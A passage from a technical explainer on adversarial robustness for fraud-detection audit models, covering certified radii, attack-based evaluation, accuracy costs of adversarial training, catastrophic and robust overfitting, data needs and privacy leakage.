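The formula assumes the least favourable case, a flat boundary between the two classes. If 90 percent of noisy copies fall on the winning side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is again 0.64. The fraud model has a flat boundary, and with σ at 0.5 it would flag about 67 percent of noisy copies of the fraudulent entry. That gives a radius of 0.22, exactly the entry's ℓ2 distance from the boundary. Doubling the noise would reduce the share to 59 percent and leave the radius at 0.22. More noise extends the guarantee only if the classifier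 can still recognise the noisier copies, and achieving that usually lowers accuracy.

The certificate also takes a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that pA is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the maximum radius only to 1.91. For the largest ledger in the study by Gronewald and colleagues, even 1,000 copies of each posting would require 280 million runs of the model.

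An ℓ2 radius also allows less change to each feature when a manipulator can alter many at once. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photo move equally, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 3/255 to each, well below the usual limit of 8/255. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on such data when the allowed changes were large. Accounting records have fewer features, and with 20 numeric ones the same radius would cover a change of 0.14 to each. But this kind of noise makes little sense for an account code or a supplier's name, so the certificate wouldn't cover some of the fields that are easiest to manipulate.

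### A test for an audit model

Most audit models will have to rely on attacks. The research on images suggests the following procedure:

1. **Hold out data.** Set aside records, including known frauds, that played no part in training or in choosing the model. With only 100 frauds, a detection rate near one half has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between models mean little.
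2. **Attack with full knowledge.** Give the attacker the parameters, the training method and every step that prepares the data. Run PGD from many starting points, and aim it at the model's score as well as its loss. AutoAttack needs changes here, because the DLR loss requires at least three classes and an audit model may have only "check" and "don't check". If the model rounds amounts or uses decision trees, the attacker needs a smooth substitute for the gradient.
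3. **Add an attack without gradients.** A simple one makes random allowed changes to a record and keeps those that make it look less suspicious. If this hides more frauds than PGD does, the PGD attack needs fixing before anyone trusts its result.
4. **Vary ε.** Start at zero and go well past the largest change that seems plausible. Then remove every limit, including the rules about which features a manipulator can touch. The attack should now be able to turn any fraud into a copy of a record that the model passes. If some frauds are still flagged, the attack is failing.
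5. **Report clean and robust figures together.** Count a fraud as missed if any of the attacks hides it. A complete result might read: "With 2 percent of genuine entries flagged, the model catches 80 percent of frauds as submitted and 55 percent when an attacker who knows its parameters changes each numeric feature by up to 0.2."
6. **Have someone else run it.** Developers' own figures were too high for 48 of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, and some of those developers had tried to follow published guidelines. An outside tester has more reason to keep looking after the first attack fails. If the developer changes the model in response to the results, the tester has to design the attacks again for the new version.

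## The cost in ordinary accuracy and false alarms

Almost all the records an audit model scores are unmanipulated. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on these records. Papers on robust models seldom show by how much, because they tend to compare a new robust model with earlier robust models rather than with one trained the ordinary way.

### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

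Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set 186 robust image classifiers beside ordinary ones. The robust models came from the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard and covered four test tracks. One of these uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photos like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For each robust model, Bunzel subtracted its clean accuracy from that of several ordinary baselines. The table gives the mean loss in percentage points:

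| Track and ε | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Matched by architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best and median baselines come from leaderboards for ordinary classifiers. Many of those models have stronger architectures than the robust ones, and some were trained on very large external image datasets, so these gaps combine the effects of architecture, data and adversarial training. The gaps still matter to a buyer who could choose the best ordinary model instead. Comparing each robust model with the best ordinary model available that year changes the gaps almost not at all, because the leading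 ordinary models came out early. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training itself lowers ordinary accuracy.

Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture for only 90 models. For another 94, the baseline uses a related network as a proxy. Many of the robust models are wide ResNets with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width, while their proxy has 40 layers and eight times the standard width. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, report 95.34 percent accuracy for the smaller network on CIFAR-10 and no figure for CIFAR-100.

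This seems to have led Bunzel to compare some CIFAR-100 models with a CIFAR-10 score. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13 percent clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.34 percent, which is the CIFAR-10 score. The largest loss on the track, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline if it belongs to the 70-layer network that *RobustBench* lists with 60.86 percent clean accuracy. Measured against the 80.75 percent that Bunzel gives for another wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the two losses would be about 5.6 and 19.9 points. The mean loss of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The exact matches give a mean of 14.0 points, but there are only ten of them.

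Proxies can also hide a loss. One robust model on the ℓ2 track appears to beat its baseline by 0.40 points, but every exact match on that track shows a loss of at least 0.84. Even exact matches aren't perfect. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track learned from extra data, and the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe when a better one exists. Both probably make the cost look smaller than it is. (Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64 percent clean accuracy, when the mean is 87.5.)

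*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) provides a partial check by comparing robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. One wide network had 85.2 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and 95.6 percent without. On ImageNet, another had 68.5 percent with it and 81.5 percent without. The CIFAR-100 results need more care because the study's largest ordinary network was evidently badly trained. It scored only 60.6 percent while smaller ones reached about 79, which makes one robust model of the same design seem to gain 8.6 points.

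The loss of ordinary accuracy has been shrinking. In Bunzel's tables, the mean clean accuracy of robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track rose from 84.6 percent for models published in 2020 to 91.4 percent for those published in 2024. On ImageNet it rose from 60.3 to 77.4 percent. A hybrid that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one comes closest to the best ordinary model on the main CIFAR-10 track, trailing it by 4.3 points.

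### Why some of the cost may be unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 or −1. It has one reliable feature, which equals the class 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

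Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. The sign of any one of them matches the class only 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the class 99.9 percent of the time. An ordinary model will rely on the weak features because together they predict the class better than the reliable one.

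If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, the reliable feature barely moves, for instance from 1 to 0.94. But the mean of the weak features moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so they look exactly as they would for the other class. The accuracy of a model that uses only their average drops from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent.

A model could try to use both kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on how well this can work. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the reliable feature is right with probability p, then

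robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × δ

Here δ is an error rate, not a change to an input. With p at 0.95 and clean accuracy at 99 percent, δ is 0.01 and the limit is 0.95 / 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.19, or 19 percent.

This follows from counting inputs. Among 10,000 clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong in 500. In those 500, the weak features indicate a different class and are almost always right. A model with 99 percent clean accuracy can make only 100 mistakes, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most 100 of the 500 conflicts, or one in five. Under attack, the two kinds of feature conflict in 9,500 inputs, and the reliable feature is right in all of them. The model can't distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones, so it again follows the reliable feature at most one time in five and gets at most 1,900 of the 10,000 inputs right. In the other 500 attacked inputs, both kinds of feature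 indicate the wrong class. A model could get those right only by predicting the class that neither kind of feature indicates, which would make it misclassify far more clean inputs.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76 percent when clean accuracy is 96 percent, and 95 percent when clean accuracy is 95 percent. A model reaches the second limit by ignoring the weak features. Giving up about five points of clean accuracy therefore raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95 percent. More training data wouldn't remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the task itself.

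The task is artificial, but many clues to fraud resemble the weak features. The wording of a description, the time of posting and the roundness of an amount are each weak evidence on their own, and a fraudster can easily change any of them. A model that stops relying on them also loses evidence that helps detect undisguised fraud.

### Two replies

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest one of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual ε of 0.031, so a training picture altered by 0.031 is still at least 0.181 away from every training picture of another class. The smallest distance was also more than twice ε on the three other data sets, after they excluded a handful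 of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

They then proved that if classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. This classifier picks the class whose region is nearest to the input. The proof does not cover the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the normal distributions in that task overlap. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues found also applies only when the attacker can move each weak feature the full distance between the two class means.

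The proof assumes that the classifier knows the full region of every class. Yang and colleagues found that pictures from different classes are far apart, but a new picture may be just as far from the known pictures of its own class. A model still has to learn which class the new picture belongs to, and they attribute the problem to this learning step. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8 percent of clean training photos correctly but only 83.5 percent of clean test photos, while an ordinary network got 93.8 percent of the test photos right.

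Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising, raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES on photos of house numbers from 91.9 to 94.1 percent, and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. The best ordinary network still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7 percent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

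In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the loss of accuracy to limited data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added training photos. They also showed how training on altered examples can make a model less accurate even when the examples are correctly labelled.

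In a version of their example, the true risk score equals the first of two features, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The training data contain no information about either feature, and training favors small weights, so the model gives both a weight of 0. A developer then adds one record in which both features are 1 and the true score is 1. The smallest weights that fit this record are 0.5 and 0.5, which improves the first weight but makes the second wrong. If the average squared value is 1 for the first feature and 4 for the second, and the features are uncorrelated with means of zero, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. Adding enough varied records would correct both weights.

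Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the developer then adversarially trains a new model on those and the original data. With 500,000 extra photos, the clean accuracy of PGD training rose from 87.3 to 91.8 percent, and its robust accuracy rose from 45.8 to 58.5 percent. An ordinary network reached 95.2 percent clean accuracy without the extra photos and 96.4 percent with them, so the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. On this evidence, extra data removed a little under half of the loss.

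With handwritten digits, however, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were scarce and reduced it only as they added more. The two results may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which, for small changes to the input, the accuracy gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks.

The dispute is still open. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several explanations and describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The argument from separation looks weaker for an audit model than for photos, because an invoice for work nobody did can match a genuine invoice in every field the model reads, and then no classifier can get both right.

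A developer can check this by measuring the distance from each known fraud to the nearest genuine entry. If manipulators alter only frauds, that distance has to exceed ε, not 2ε, because the genuine entries don't move. Frauds closer than that cause errors that better training can't remove, although the developer could add a field that separates them from genuine entries, such as proof of delivery.

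### Which classes lose most

An average loss can conceal a much larger one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network with and without PGD examples on CIFAR-10, which has equally many photos of each class. These are the error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes, with ε at 8/255:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, PGD-trained | Error under attack, PGD-trained |
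|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

The ordinary network got every attacked photo wrong, so all four classes gained some protection from adversarial training. The cat class lost the most clean accuracy, 23.5 points, and gained the least protection.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a single feature has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 for genuine entries, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for frauds, which take more varied forms. If the classes are equally common, the threshold with the lowest average error is −0.34. It misses 12.1 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 4.8 percent of genuine entries. An attacker with an ε of 1 can move each class one unit closer to the other, and the threshold that minimises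 error under attack is 0.24. On clean entries, that threshold misses 18.9 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 1.3 percent of genuine entries. Average clean error rises by only 1.6 points, but the increase comes entirely from missed frauds, since false alarms fall.

In this example the developer could undo the damage by moving the threshold back. That wouldn't have been enough on CIFAR-10, where clean error rose even for cars and ships, so the network had become worse at telling classes apart.

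In simulations with a simple linear classifier, *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) found that accuracy on the rare class fell as the imbalance between classes grew. Under attack, the classifier made more errors on that class after adversarial training than after ordinary training. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, adversarial training still improved overall accuracy under attack.

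Xu and colleagues proposed giving extra weight to classes whose error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, handling clean and boundary error separately. *GF-Score* (2026) lists later methods with the same aim. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) tests one of the simpler ideas, better labelling during training, and reports that it reduced the imbalance between classes by 5.73 percent, a modest gain. An audit model's developer should at least count missed cases separately for each type of fraud. With 20 known examples of a type, one extra miss raises the miss rate by five percentage points, so only large losses in detection will be visible.

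### When the hardened model catches more fraud

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 entries, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its ordinary model catches 90 percent of undisguised frauds and flags 1 percent of genuine entries. An adversarially trained version catches 85 percent and flags 2 percent. These rates are invented, and real ones, such as those measured on card-fraud models, would give different results.

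If nobody disguises anything, the ordinary model catches 900 frauds and raises 9,990 false alarms. The hardened model catches 850 and raises 19,980 false alarms, twice as many. About one in 25 of the entries it flags is a fraud, compared with one in 12 for the ordinary model. Its accuracy is only one point lower, 98.0 percent against 99.0, which is a smaller loss than any of the averages for image classifiers.

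Manipulation changes the comparison. Let the ordinary model catch 10 percent of manipulated frauds and the hardened model 60 percent. If a share q of the frauds are manipulated, the number caught is

ordinary: 900 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 900 − 800q

hardened: 850 × (1 − q) + 600 × q = 850 − 250q

The two are equal when 550q = 50, so the hardened model catches more once over about 9 percent of frauds are manipulated.

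This ignores the extra false alarms. At a q of 20 percent, the hardened model catches 800 frauds and the ordinary model catches 740, but the hardened model adds about 167 needless checks for each of the 60 extra frauds. If catching a fraud is worth 100 needless checks, the hardened model is the better choice only when q is above 27 percent. If it is worth 1,000, the threshold is 11 percent. If it is worth fewer than 20, the ordinary model is better even when every fraud is manipulated.

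The calculation also assumes that somebody reads every flagged entry. Suppose the auditors have time for only 5,000 and pick them at random from those the model flags:

| Frauds manipulated | Every flag checked: ordinary | Every flag checked: hardened | 5,000 checked: ordinary | 5,000 checked: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 850 | 413 | 204 |
| 10% | 820 | 825 | 379 | 198 |
| 50% | 500 | 725 | 238 | 175 |
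| 80% | 260 | 650 | 127 | 158 |

With this limit, the hardened model does better only when more than 70 percent of frauds are manipulated. It raises twice as many false alarms, so it has to flag twice as many frauds for the same share of its flags to be correct. The 70 percent threshold applies to any capacity up to about 10,000 checks.

Picking at random ignores the model's scores, so it is better to raise the hardened model's threshold until it flags about as many entries as the ordinary one. Suppose that at 1 percent false alarms the hardened model catches 78 percent of undisguised frauds and 50 percent of manipulated ones. It then finds 780 − 280q frauds, which is more than the ordinary model finds once q exceeds 23 percent, with no extra false alarms. The developer can measure these detection rates on a validation set.

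Estimating q is harder, because the frauds a company knows about are mostly the ones its current model caught. If half of all frauds are manipulated, the ordinary model catches 450 unmanipulated frauds and 50 manipulated ones, so only 10 percent of known cases are manipulated. At the original break-even point of 9 percent, the share among known cases would be about 1 percent. So even a company that has hardly ever seen a manipulated fraud might already catch more fraud with the hardened model. Random checks of entries the model didn't flag would give a fairer estimate, but with one fraud per 1,000 entries, finding even a few would take thousands of checks.

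## The cost in computation and data, and training runs that fail

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training and needs more data. Some time-saving shortcuts can leave a model with no resistance to manipulated inputs, even though its training loss looks normal.

### Counting the work

Each parameter update in ordinary training takes one forward pass, which calculates the model's outputs and loss, and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. PGD training adds a forward and a backward pass for every attack step, so an attack with K steps needs about K + 1 of each per update. Training with a seven-step attack should therefore take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

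Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report times close to this for a wide network on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, or 6.9 times as long. On ImageNet, an earlier team trained against a 30-step attack, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training and needed 128 graphics processors. An adversarially trained model runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size.

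A small audit model that normally trains in ten minutes would take about 80 minutes with seven-step training, which few developers would mind. The extra time matters more if the model is large, or if the developer has to train many versions to choose ε and the weight on adversarial examples.

### Free adversarial training

PGD training throws away some useful work. The backward pass that updates the parameters can also give the gradient with respect to the input, at almost no extra cost. Shafahi and colleagues use both:

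1. Add the current changes to a batch of records, and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Use one gradient to update the parameters and the other to move each change by ε, clipping it to the limit.
3. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all, then start the next batch from the changes left over from this one.

When each batch gets m updates in a row, dividing the number of passes through the data by m keeps the total work constant. With m at 8, a schedule of 200 passes becomes 25.

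On CIFAR-10, this took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training. The network had 86.0 percent clean accuracy and 46.3 percent robust accuracy, compared with 87.3 and 45.5 percent for seven-step PGD training. On ImageNet, training a network took under 50 hours on four graphics processors. Its robust accuracy was 43.4 percent at an ε of 2/255, but its clean accuracy was 64.4 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for an ordinary network.

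Free training didn't always match PGD training. On ImageNet at an ε of 4/255, training against just two PGD steps gave 36.3 percent robust accuracy, compared with 31.8 percent for free training. The two-step PGD training also gave better clean accuracy, but took about 3.5 times as long.

### One step with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM, which needs only two forward and two backward passes per update. Mądry and colleagues had found that FGSM training failed on photos, but Wong and colleagues made it work by starting each attack from a random point in the perturbation set. They then compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, using the same small network and the same techniques for speeding up training:

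| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Their best-known result is a network that reached 45 percent robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, 783 times faster than the original PGD training code, which took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. The one-step attack accounts for only a small part of that speedup. With a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, seven-step PGD training reached 45 percent in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack was only 2.8 times faster. When PGD training ran for longer, it ended 4.6 points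 ahead of the best one-step network, so the claim that one step is "as effective" is only roughly true.

The evidence that the resistance is real is stronger for handwritten digits. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact share of digits that two small networks would classify correctly under any change of up to 0.1. It was 96.8 percent for the network trained with the one-step method and 96.7 percent for the one trained with PGD.

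### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which one-step training suddenly loses nearly all resistance to PGD. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such run on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 percent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent.

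The earlier example comparing FGSM with PGD, in which FGSM steps past the peak in the loss, suggests how this happens. A network can reduce its FGSM training loss by forming a similar curve around each training example, so that the loss peaks partway through the step and is low at the end. *SORA* found this sort of pattern in a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255. Its accuracy was high when FGSM used a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to resist.

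Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this bending by comparing the gradient at an input x with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)

Here η (eta) is a random change within the ε limit. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass when their network collapsed. For the linear fraud model it is always 1, so FGSM keeps finding the worst case and the model can't fail in this way. Even small neural networks can collapse, though, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it happen in one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Setting one filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

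Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to changes that move every feature by the full ε. It still gave 50.6 percent robust accuracy, against 50.5 percent without the restriction, so variety wasn't essential when the attack took many steps. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the changes smaller, which keeps FGSM within the region where the loss is nearly straight. If r is the step size divided by ε, the typical (root-mean-square) change to each feature is

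ε × √(1/3 + r²/2 − r³/6)

With a step of 10/255 and an ε of 8/255, r is 1.25 and the typical change is about 7.1/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as the version with one, at 45.4 percent against 45.6, when both stopped training early. If r is 2, which means a step of 16/255, every feature ends up at its limit wherever it started, so the typical change is exactly ε. Training with that step collapsed in Wong and colleagues' table.

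This explanation accounts for more of the evidence, but variety may still matter for one-step attacks. *SORA* draws a random step size for each feature and reports that this consistently prevents the collapse.

### Detecting and preventing it

A developer who watches only the training loss will miss the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a network every 100 batches as it failed. Between two copies, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44 to 11 percent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. Pan also measured the training loss at points between a running average of the network's earlier parameters and its collapsed parameters. The loss varied by no more than 7.5 percent, but robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent. Training therefore had little tendency to undo the collapse.

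After each pass through the training data, Wong and colleagues attack one batch of it with five steps of PGD and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. The attack has to be strong enough to reveal the failure. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three small steps of PGD rose to 86 percent while ten steps were defeating the network. *SORA* gives an earlier warning, with almost no extra computation, by comparing the direction of the gradient used to make each attack with that of the gradient at the attacked input. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD.

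Stopping early rescues some robustness, but often at a high price. The FGSM run without a random start kept 38.9 percent robust accuracy when Wong and colleagues stopped it before the collapse, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1 percent. Developers have three main ways to keep training instead:

- **Use a random start and a moderate step.** On CIFAR-10, a step of 1.25 times ε worked up to an ε of 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero.
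- **Penalise bending.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a term to the loss that rewards high gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at an ε of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than FGSM training. That uses up most of the saving over seven-step PGD.
- **Go back to averaged parameters.** After each batch, Pan updates a running average made up of 99.95 percent of the old average and 0.05 percent of the current parameters. If accuracy under PGD on held-out photos falls more than eight points below its best so far, training restarts from the average.

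Pan tested the third remedy with a more elaborate one-step method and the test protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5 percent, the same as for PGD training with averaged parameters, and a run took about one hour instead of two. But Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53 percent. The reset also can't prevent failure in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapses too. In one failed run, the collapse in robustness showed up on the test photos but not on the held-out photos.

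An average over several training runs can hide one that collapsed. In Pan's comparison, the method ELLE has a mean robust accuracy of 32.5 percent with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would fit two runs near 47 percent and one near 3. A developer who uses one-step training should therefore test each finished model against attacks, including any model retrained on next year's data.

For most audit models, the simplest protection against a failed training run is to train with a multi-step attack, which takes more computation. This protection is incomplete, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger values of ε.

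### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also fail more gradually, through what Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they found that robust accuracy on test photos peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training photos kept improving. They found this on several sets of photos and with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits.

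In catastrophic overfitting, the attack used in training stops working. In robust overfitting, the attack still works, but the network's learned resistance to changes in its training photos doesn't carry over to new ones.

Early stopping helps because it keeps the version of the model from before the decline, which the developer can find by attacking validation records. Rice and colleagues reported that ordinary PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods, including TRADES. Some of the apparent differences between methods may therefore come from when their developers stopped training.

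Early stopping is harder with few known frauds. If the held-out set contains 100 frauds, an eight-point fall in the detection rate means eight more are missed, which could happen by chance. Pan's eight-point rule relied on 1,000 held-out photos and would often give false warnings with only 100 frauds.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the two kinds of overfitting separate problems, because their penalty prevented the sudden collapse but robustness still declined slightly in longer runs. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) argues that both involve memorising particular training patterns too strongly. Even if the two share this cause, a developer still has to watch for both.

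### Why robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed with a simple model that learning to resist manipulated inputs can take far more examples than learning to classify clean ones. In the model, each of the two classes follows a normal distribution, and their means are negatives of each other.

Suppose each record has 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 for frauds and −1 for genuine entries, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5. A developer reverses the signs of the genuine training records, averages all the training records and uses the result as the weights of a linear model. If an attacker can change every feature by 0.5, the expected results are:

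| Training records | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 29% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The ideal weights are all 1. With one training record, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, so the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on clean records because the errors mostly cancel across 10,000 features. But an attacker shifts each feature in the direction that hurts the score most, so the errors add up. A typical record scores 10,000 on the correct side of zero, and the attack can shift that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.5 × 40,700 = 20,350. With ten records, the weights are less noisy and the largest shift is about 7,500, which is usually not enough to change the answer.

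Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap between the records needed for clean accuracy and those needed for robustness can grow with the number of features. If the noise increases with the fourth root of that number, one record is still enough for high clean accuracy. With any training method, the records needed for robustness grow roughly with the square root of the number of features, so 100 times as many features require about ten times as many records. In this task, unlike that of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can be both robust and accurate, but a developer with too few records can't find one.

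The result depends on the kind of data. For features that take only two values, Schmidt and colleagues found that a model can remove small changes by applying a threshold to each feature, and then needs few examples. Mądry and colleagues' digit network learned to do something similar. Thresholding might also help with yes-or-no fields in an accounting record if a manipulator could only change the values slightly, but in practice the manipulator can change a yes to a no.

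### Unlabelled data, synthetic images and scale

The extra examples don't all need labels. In the example above, a model trained on one labelled record classifies more than 99.9 percent of clean records correctly, so it can label nine more, as in the robust self-training described in the previous section. Training on all ten gives a robust model. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves that this works in Schmidt and colleagues' model. On CIFAR-10, its version of the method improved on the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five percentage points.

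This depends on the first model's labels being mostly right, which is unlikely for rare frauds. In the previous section's example, only about one in 12 of the entries the ordinary model flagged was fraudulent. A hardened model trained on those labels would learn to treat many genuine entries as frauds. Unlabelled ledgers could still supply many varied genuine entries, but someone would have to confirm the frauds.

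Researchers then replaced collected photos with synthetic ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used an image generator to produce up to 50 million training pictures, and reached 70.7 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside photos. In a 2025 paper, Pan and three colleagues ask whether such scores are inflated because some synthetic images closely resemble the test photos. In accounting, a developer could also generate synthetic frauds, but only the kinds that the generator's training data or design covers.

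Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They fitted formulas called scaling laws to the results and found that earlier record-holders had used computing power inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, they beat the previous record with 20 percent less training computation. Their largest effort reached 73.7 percent robust accuracy.

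The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90 percent on the altered photos, because some no longer match their labels. The predicted ceiling is therefore partly due to the test. But the best network is still about 16 points below that ceiling, and the researchers consider it impractical to close most of the gap with more data and computation alone.

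Bunzel lists a higher record for CIFAR-10, 75.28 percent robust accuracy with 93.6 percent clean accuracy. However, this is the modified network described earlier, and its robust accuracy fell to 73.1 percent when the attack used a substitute gradient, so 73.7 percent remains the more credible record. Bunzel's 2026 survey includes no CIFAR-10 model from 2025 or 2026. Pan's newer results, at around 50 percent, come from a much smaller network trained only on the original photos. A higher score may exist outside the leaderboard, but progress on this test seems to have slowed since 2024.

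### What a robust model reveals about its training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran such attacks on image classifiers and found that adversarial training multiplied the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5. For example, if an attacker could tell members from non-members 55 percent of the time with an ordinary model, an increase of that size would raise the figure to 72.5 percent.

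Robust overfitting helps explain why adversarially trained networks can reveal which examples were in their training data. Under a seven-step PGD attack, Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified all of its training photos correctly but only 50 percent of test photos. Someone could attack a photo and guess that it was in the training data only if the network still classified it correctly. With equal numbers of training and other photos, these guesses would be right 75 percent of the time. Song and colleagues found that leakage also depends on the network's capacity, so the larger networks that help with robustness may make the problem worse.

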